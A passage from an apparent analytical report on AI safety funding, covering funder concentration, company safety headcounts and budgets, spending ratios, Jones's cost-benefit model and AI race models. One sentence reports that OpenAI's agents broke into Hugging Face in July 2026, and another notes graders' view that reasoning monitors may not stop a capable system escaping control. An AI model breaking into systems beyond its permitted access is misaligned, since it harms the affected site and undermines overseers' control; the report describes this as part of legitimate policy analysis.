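Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025, or about a fifth of its giving across all causes. Moskovitz also supports other funders in the table. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn is providing the other $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons.

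Because funding is so concentrated, a large project has few other funders to approach if Coefficient rejects it. The Resolution grant was slightly larger than the combined 2025 giving of every other funder in the table. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions by requiring active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. The change helps researchers who would otherwise wait months, but it leaves fewer people to catch mistakes.

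The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons spread grant decisions among more people, even though they share donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time evaluators in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen. BlueDot's 1,276 grants totaled $9.2 million, an average of about $7,000, while Coefficient's 2025 grants averaged about $1.8 million.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

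The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of safety funding that depends on an AI company's value. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It supplies 9% to 14% of the 2026 safety total, depending on the count.

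Less direct ties are more common. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round, and that the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). The funders linked to these investors (Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic) make up 64% of Manifund's expected 2026 total. Most large funders therefore have some history with the companies whose models their grantees study. Their grants may not come from Anthropic shares, however, since Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt were already rich from Facebook, Skype and Google.

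The dependence could grow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, charities would receive $37 billion annually, and 5% of that would equal everything Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026. But Ransohoff assumed that both companies would list their shares at high valuations, and donors have not said how they would divide the money among causes.

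A crash in AI shares would cut grants from the OpenAI Foundation and future Anthropic donors. TNW argues that the case for auditing AI would grow stronger at the same time. Coefficient would be less exposed, because its present money comes mainly from Facebook. There is a precedent in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund McAleese estimates gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

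Money from AI companies could also influence what researchers choose to study or criticize. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, so it could investigate OpenAI without relying on the company for its budget. That would be harder if the OpenAI Foundation became Redwood's main funder.

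Funders have adopted several safeguards:

- Coefficient gives away any shares it receives from investing in AI or biosecurity companies. Coefficient Giving sends them to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity, so that its policy grants cannot raise the value of its own holdings. It may choose other recipients later.
- Coefficient Giving also discourages its staff from joining the boards of grantees and bars them from trading in certain companies.
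- Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its pooled fund.

Coefficient's rule on shares covers the foundation's own investments, and its rule on trading covers its staff. Neither requires Coefficient's donors to sell their AI holdings. Astralis has the strictest policy on funding sources, but even if it reached its full target, it would supply only about 5% of the 2026 total.

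## What AI companies put into safety, and the ratio to capability spending

No frontier developer appears to publish a full safety budget. Judging roughly from staff counts, the largest developers together spend between $0.4 billion and $5 billion a year on safety. With outside grants added, safety investment in 2026 comes to between $1.20 and $5.50 for every $100 of capability investment. The often repeated ratio of 1 to 10,000 is wrong for 2026 by any reasonable measure.

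### Substitutes for a safety budget

The compute expense in Anthropic's prospectus, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), does not separate safety research from capability research. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to make such costs sound small, so even a low safety figure in the prospectus would be weak evidence of low spending.

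Developers publish system cards with new models to describe the tests they ran and the results. A card can show that a company tested for dangerous abilities, but it usually doesn't show how many people did the testing or what it cost.

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated that about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%, work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a summary of her column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), called the investment in safety roles "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

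Mentat points out that the count does not define "safety role", although alignment research, attack testing, content moderation and policy are different jobs. Companies also vary widely around the average, from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. Those figures leave roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, which looks low for two companies with large safety programs and suggests a narrow definition. A headcount also misses engineers who spend part of their time on safety, and it does not measure compute, the largest cost in AI research.

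**Published papers.** *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures safety's share of the research that AI companies publish. It tests a common belief among safety researchers, who tend to rank Anthropic first, then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, with the Chinese developers last. Its author considers the measurement accurate but doubts that it has much connection to what people want to know.

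That caution applies to any count of papers, including the AI safety research series from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Suppose a company publishes 100 capability papers and 10 safety papers a year, making safety 9% of the total. If it then withholds 80 of the capability papers to protect them from competitors, safety's share of published papers rises to 33% with no extra safety work. Paper counts also give equal weight to a paper that took two people a month and one that took a thousand chips and a year.

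The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the 2026 grades for nine companies are based mostly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. Five companies also answered a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, so their grades depend more on what they choose to publish.

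Companies across the industry scored lowest on existential safety, which means keeping very capable systems under human control. The graders gave credit for interpretability research and for monitoring the reasoning that models write out, but judged these measures not enough to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping control. Axios notes that the panel consists largely of researchers and advocates already worried about advanced AI. The grades are informed opinions about results, so a company could spend a great deal on safety and still earn a poor one.

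### OpenAI's promised 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, for use over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after both of its leaders resigned.

OpenAI never published how much compute the team received. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed.

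The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and that amount stayed fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the pledged compute would make up only about 0.7% of its total by mid-2026. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have provided about 27 times as much in that third year.

OpenAI told the press that it was merging the team into its other research groups. One commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional defends this approach in principle, arguing that safety has to be part of developing any complex system. Another replies that OpenAI closed the team because its leaders had left in protest at how the company treated safety. Either way, the merger made the spending harder for outsiders to measure, because safety work spread across every research group has no budget line of its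 own and no leader who can say publicly that it is short of chips.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It needed the weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay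 if necessary.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. If Olson's count was right and Anthropic had fewer than 170 safety staff in March, this would enlarge the team by well over half. At an assumed $1 million a person, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year, only about 0.3% of Anthropic's likely compute bill for 2026.

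Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

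The two judgments are compatible. A company can lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks, but AI as a whole may barely slow because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep testing new methods and run other experiments on the chips reserved for pretraining.

In the same model, another of Amodei's measures has a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six weeks because it applies to every new model and slows the research directly. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The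 AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown, so its forecasters may be inclined to see a company's voluntary steps as small.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. A third said that transferring staff and working on security were real sacrifices.

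Delays also barely appear in spending figures. Anthropic pays for its rented chips whether or not it is pretraining on them, so its accounts might show no safety cost. The cost is in lost sales. At November's rate, Anthropic takes in about $9.3 billion every six weeks. If a late model reduced that by 5% (an invented figure), the delay would cost about $470 million, more than a year's pay for all 373 people in Olson's count at $1 million each.

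Amodei wants developers to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. These evaluators could check whether a team received the chips its company had promised, which no outsider could do for the superalignment team.

### Estimating company safety spending

The estimate below starts from Olson's count, since no company publishes the figure itself.

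1. **Low estimate.** If each of the 373 safety staff costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, they cost about $0.4 billion. This leaves out their compute entirely.
2. **High estimate.** If safety staff use as much compute per person as everyone else, their share of the research budget matches their 3.4% share of the workforce. Capability investment in 2026, which includes in-house safety research, is roughly $95 billion to $153 billion, and 3.4% of that is $3.2 billion to $5.2 billion.

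The high estimate could still be too low, because the 11,000 employees include sales and support staff, and safety researchers make up a larger share of research staff alone. But people who run the largest training jobs probably use far more compute than most safety researchers. The count is from March and omits Meta and the Chinese developers.

EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page, offers guesses of safety's share of the budget at three companies: 1% to 3% at OpenAI, 5% to 8% at Anthropic and 3% to 5% at Google DeepMind. In dollars, that is $400 million to $700 million a year at Anthropic and $300 million to $600 million at Google DeepMind. Together the two ranges come to $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion, which falls within the estimate above but supports it only weakly. The page pairs Anthropic's figure with annual revenue of $9 billion, which the company passed long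 ago. Olson's count also leaves only about 170 people for the two companies, which works out to $4 million to $8 million per person. That is plausible only if most of the money pays for compute or the headcount is too narrow.

### Working out the ratio

Outside funders expect to commit about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. The table shows the ratio of that sum to three measures of AI spending, first on its own and then with company safety work included.

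| Measure of AI spending, 2026 | Amount | Outside safety funding as a share | With company safety work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending (Gartner) | $2.75 trillion | 0.07%, or 1 to 1,500 | 0.07% to 0.26% |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720 billion to $740 billion | 0.25%, or 1 to 400 | 0.25% to 1.0% |
| Capability investment | $95 billion to $153 billion | 1.2% to 1.9%, or about 1 to 50 or 80 | 1.2% to 5.5% |

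The low figures in the last column combine the $0.4 billion estimate of company spending with the more cautious count of outside funding, $1.44 billion, so they are no higher than the figures for outside funding alone. The high figures combine the high estimate of company spending with $1.85 billion of outside funding.

The estimate of capability investment includes the companies' safety research, so the last row subtracts it. At the top of the range, companies spend $95 billion, of which $3.2 billion is for safety, leaving $91.8 billion for capability. Outside funding brings safety spending to $5.1 billion, or 5.5% of capability spending.

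The choice of denominator depends on the question:

- **All AI spending** shows how small safety is beside the whole market. It is a poor guide to risk, because buying a phone with AI features lowers the ratio without making any model more dangerous. Removing the $393 billion that Gartner once forecast for such phones would raise the ratio by a sixth, with no change in safety work.
- **Capital expenditure** is useful for comparing safety with the construction boom, and it comes from company guidance, so it is the firmest of the three denominators. But the equipment lasts for years and mostly serves customers, while safety money pays largely for people.
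- **Capability investment** is the right comparison for judging how the industry divides its research effort. It is also the least certain, since both halves of the ratio are estimates.

The ratio is lower when it counts money paid rather than money committed. If only half of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion reached researchers in 2026, outside funding would fall to $1.35 billion, or 0.05% of all AI spending. Government money makes less difference, since the UK institute's budget of roughly $80 million would add about 4% to the outside total.

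The ratio has probably improved. Outside funding was about 0.03% of Gartner's total in 2025 and will be 0.05% to 0.07% in 2026, although the 2025 count is incomplete.

### Where 1 to 10,000 comes from

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with the figure of 10,000 to 1 for capability versus safety investment. It then compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building human-level AI with about $10 million of public-sector safety research, which gives the same ratio.

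That calculation compares private spending on capability with public spending on safety. It leaves out the companies' own safety spending and the foundations that pay for most independent research. It also leaves out much of the public spending, because the $10 million is the page's figure for the American safety institute alone. The page lists another $100 million for the British institute and $50 million for Canada's. It estimates worldwide spending on safety research at $250 million to $400 million. With the same $100 billion for capability, the ratio would be between 250 and 400 to 1.

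The figures are also old. Outside safety funding alone is $1.85 billion in 2026, so for the ratio to be 1 to 10,000, AI spending would have to reach $18.5 trillion, almost seven times Gartner's total for every kind of AI product.

Olson's 3.4% is a share of staff, equal to one safety specialist for every 28 other employees. Safety's share of spending could be much lower if those specialists get less compute. The staff ratio and the 1 to 10,000 figure measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of progress.

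### Whether commercial pressure pays for safety

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can make companies do more for safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Safety methods that one company publishes can also spread to the others at little cost.

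Lazzaro (2024) offers some independent support for the hiring argument, suggesting in Fortune that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. If skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety, a safety program is partly a recruiting cost, and companies will spend more on it as they compete for more staff.

Events in November 2026 also fit the theory. Deutscher reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published a post on many of the same topics and wrote that they, too, had delayed their next flagship model. But this is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example caused the delay, because a company can write a post in hours, while it would normally decide to delay its main model much earlier. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believed OpenAI had slowed down because of its own safety problems that autumn.

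The opposing view is that companies pay for the safety work that helps them sell and neglect the rest, such as research on controlling systems that do not exist yet. If this view is right, companies should do worst on existential safety, and the AI Safety Index found that they do. The superalignment team's experience also fits this view. The team worked on a problem with no customers and, according to Fortune, lost the competition for chips.

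Both arguments can be true of different kinds of safety work, in which case growth has mixed effects. A company with a growing budget that keeps safety at 3.4% of it spends more on safety every year without improving the ratio. Even keeping the share constant requires safety work to grow as fast as the company. Mentat mentions reports that OpenAI planned to almost double its staff in 2026. If its safety staff stayed at about 200 while the total doubled, their share would halve.

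Public shareholders could add to the pressure to cut safety work. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company worth $1 trillion that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Anthropic has some legal protection because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its seven founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company they control, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily force it to cut safety work. But none of these rules sets a minimum for safety spending, so the amount depends on what the founders and managers want.

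AI companies' motives are hard to infer from their statements. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively. Mowshowitz found in the October prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. The delay is evidence against the claim that companies never accept a cost that doesn't bring in sales, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value.

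Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works best for a company that leads the field, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else. Safety money raised this way comes with much more capability money. If a developer devotes 5% of its research budget to safety, each extra dollar of safety work comes with $19 of capability work, and whether that reduces the risk depends on how much more a dollar of safety work achieves than a dollar of capability work. Grants from outside funders do not bring capability spending with them, so a dollar from an outside funder is hard to compare with a dollar from a company, even where both pay for the same research.

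## How much should go to safety: economic models and proposed shares

Estimates from economic models of how much to spend on AI safety range from nothing to more than a fifth of national output. They depend mostly on the chance of a catastrophe and how much each dollar lowers it, and nobody has measured either. Proposals to devote a fixed share of research budgets or computing to safety would require very roughly $4 billion to $50 billion a year. Funders and companies now commit perhaps $2 billion to $7 billion.

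### The price of a 1% risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life. This is what people or governments will pay to cut the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. American agencies use about $10 million when they set safety rules. The short version of the argument has three steps:

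1. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.
2. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that is $5,000 a year.
3. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so $5,000 is nearly 6% of it. Jones rounds this to 5%.

The result is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the whole risk. Spending that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth at most a tenth as much.

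Jones compares spending on AI safety with the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was ideal. The comparison shows that a society will accept large losses to avoid deaths, but it doesn't establish how large those losses should be.

### Jones's model

The full model also allows for the possibility that safety spending does little. A typical person has income y over a period of T years and divides it between consumption c and spending x on lowering the risk. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. The person chooses x to maximize

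u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what the last dollar of consumption is worth, and the right side is what a dollar buys in extra chance of survival. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

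Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk along this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending removes a fraction φ of it. The constant α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α by choosing a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
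|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of that part removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger passes (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In the baseline, optimal safety spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline optimum to 29.5%.

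Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 160 times what outside funders worldwide expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

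### When the best amount is zero

A third of the simulations called for no spending at all. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × (value of the removable risk, in years of income) < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The product falls to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if a year's GDP is only a fifth as effective. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. In each of these cases, the best amount to spend is zero.

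The model's large results also appear to depend on an inconsistency in its units. It uses ten years of spending to calculate the effect on risk, but seems to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The fall in risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, so the supposedly best plan costs four times its benefit. In a simpler example from slides Jones presented in August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which would cost $85,000 a person for a benefit of $25,000.

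Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. The results below use this correction, which Jones did not make.

| Risk with no spending | Best yearly spending, as published | Best yearly spending, counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | Nothing |
| 5% | Not published | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | Not published | 15.8% of GDP |

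Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, some spending would still be worthwhile in only about one in six of Jones's simulations, or in about half of those with risks of up to 10%.

A result from information security supports the correction. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The same limit applies to Jones's curve. The half of a 1% risk that spending can remove is an expected loss of $50,000 a person, so optimal spending totals at most about $18,000 a person, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years. Even 1% of GDP would be justified only if spending were several times as effective as the baseline assumes.

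### How much the first dollars achieve

Present spending may still be too low even after the correction, because Jones's curve may greatly understate what the first few billion dollars can do. On that curve, they are barely more productive per dollar than the next trillion, but in most fields the first researchers take the most promising problems.

Jones also gives a rule of thumb that allows for this. If raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the best total is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 a person. Jones expresses this as 1.8% of GDP, but spread over ten years it comes to about $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans. That is far less than $310 billion but far more than anyone spends now.

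The two versions give very different values for the next grant. Suppose Americans face a 1% risk, spend $2 billion on AI safety and add another $20 million.

- By the rule of thumb, the extra money lowers the risk by one in a million. At $10 million a life, this is worth $3.4 billion.
- On the baseline curve, it is worth about $7 million, less than it costs.

The two versions differ by a factor of more than 400, which is much larger than most disagreements about the size of the risk. Nobody has data that could settle which is closer to the truth.

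A break-even calculation doesn't require choosing a curve. Valuing each American life at $10 million gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion of safety work pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. That is a low threshold for a research program with a real chance of solving part of the problem. But no experiment could detect so small a change, so funders have to use their judgment about whether a project would reduce the risk by that much.

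### What governments have paid to avoid extinction

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compared the value Jones puts on a life with the value implied by spending on asteroids, another threat to everyone. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid killing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,100 expected lives, which implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

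In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans said asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA should not do it, so public opposition doesn't explain the low figure. Chevalier suggests it is low because voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities and because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free. With AI, a country that restrains its own developers may also tempt others to speed up.

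Low spending on asteroid defense helps predict what governments will do, but it is weak evidence of what they should do. It may mean that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or that governments neglect rare disasters. Asteroid defense also has an advantage over AI safety, because engineers know how to deflect an asteroid and successfully tested the method on a harmless one in 2022, whereas AI safety has no comparable test.

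### How much capability investment pays

Jones takes the development of AI as given, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) estimates how much the world should invest in AI if nothing goes wrong. In the model, investment buys computing power and better methods. More computing power lets AI do a larger fraction of human tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

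*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Goldman estimates actual AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion. The optimal figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of their work, reaching that point even one year sooner could be worth trillions.

Potlogea and Ho then accounted for the possibility that investors might not capture all the benefits of their research and might doubt that full automation is possible. This lowered the optimal investment to about 15% of world output, still many times the actual figure. Potlogea and Ho do not know exactly why the gap is so large. They also consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, which is a good reason to distrust its investment figures for the same period.

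The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists what the model omits, including competition between companies, shortages of training data and a realistic account of how workers change jobs. The most important omission for safety is any harm from AI. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

The two models' figures can be combined to compare an investment with the risk it adds. If investing $25 trillion raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the added risk would cost Americans alone $34 trillion, at $10 million a life. An investment that looks far too small in GATE could therefore be far too large once that risk is counted.

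An earlier model by Jones assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People would accept a 33% risk if they value each doubling of income equally, but 2% or less if each doubling matters less to them as they get richer. If AI also halved death rates from disease, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%. Small changes in assumptions about what people want can therefore turn a strong case for slowing down into a strong case for going ahead.

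### Why competitors spend too little

These models all have a single decision-maker, while real developers compete. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

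Each team also has a level of "enmity", e, toward the others, ranging from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability varies between teams, compared with what they can gain by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these effects balance when

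safety = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In every row of the table, danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's progress. A leader who knows the size of its lead can be careful if the lead is large, but has a reason to cut precautions if it is small.

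More rivals can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 5 and enmity between teams is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

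*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, fits part of this account. Pairs of players raced by choosing safe or unsafe actions. Unsafe actions brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players toward unsafe actions. Because the setback affected only the player who took the risk, the experiment is weaker evidence about dangers that affect everyone.

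### Shared danger and a common rule

In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety level matters. In later models, every company's research adds to the danger during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies advancing from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Each company gains by arriving first but takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. When they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under a common rule that maximizes their joint gain.

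The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so Gan's numbers are useful for comparing policies but don't estimate the actual risk. One comparison bears directly on proposals for a fixed safety share:

| Compute every company must give to safety | Compute racing companies give to capability research | Risk while racing | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
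| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fivefold increase in safety compute lowers the risk by less than a third while the companies keep racing, because they respond to the lower danger by speeding up. The model probably overstates this response. Its companies earn nothing from customers, so at a 25% safety share they put all their remaining compute into research, though real companies also have bills to pay. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts capability research to less than 0.1% of compute. If a rule could delay completion by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

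If only one of the three companies slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond in their own interest, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds every company.

Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, finds that more competitors raise the risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. Openness raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it means knowing how far ahead a rival is, but lowers it in Gan's, where it means having everything the rival has. If every company immediately published all its findings, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies fall well short of this because they release work late and keep some of it private.

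High risk alone can also keep companies from racing. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain in that model when capabilities are hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models research that endangers all companies, and adds a delay before rivals can see what a company has built internally. Monitoring can support an agreement in these models, unlike in the 2013 model, which has no agreement to support.

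### Proposals for a fixed share

In the best-known proposal, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Companies are likely to spend $95 billion to $153 billion on capability in 2026, and a third of that would be $32 billion to $51 billion. That is about ten times the high estimate of current safety spending and roughly a hundred times the low one. "Ethical use" covers more than preventing catastrophes, so some existing work outside those estimates would count toward the third.

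A fixed share for safety is easy to state and grows with the budget, but it is harder to enforce because a company can relabel ordinary product work as safety. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a legal minimum meant to avoid this problem. Companies would have to devote a fixed share of their compute to "transparent" safety research or donate it to outside nonprofits. They would publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company could still use this compute for capability research, but it would be paying for work that also benefits all its competitors.

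The minimum share for safety would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability work. It would rise to perhaps 25% once regulators had seen that the rules worked. A second rule would reserve about 70% of compute for outside customers, leaving only 5% for capability research once the safety minimum reached 25%. Gan's results suggest that the second rule matters more, since it stops companies from responding to safer conditions by racing faster.

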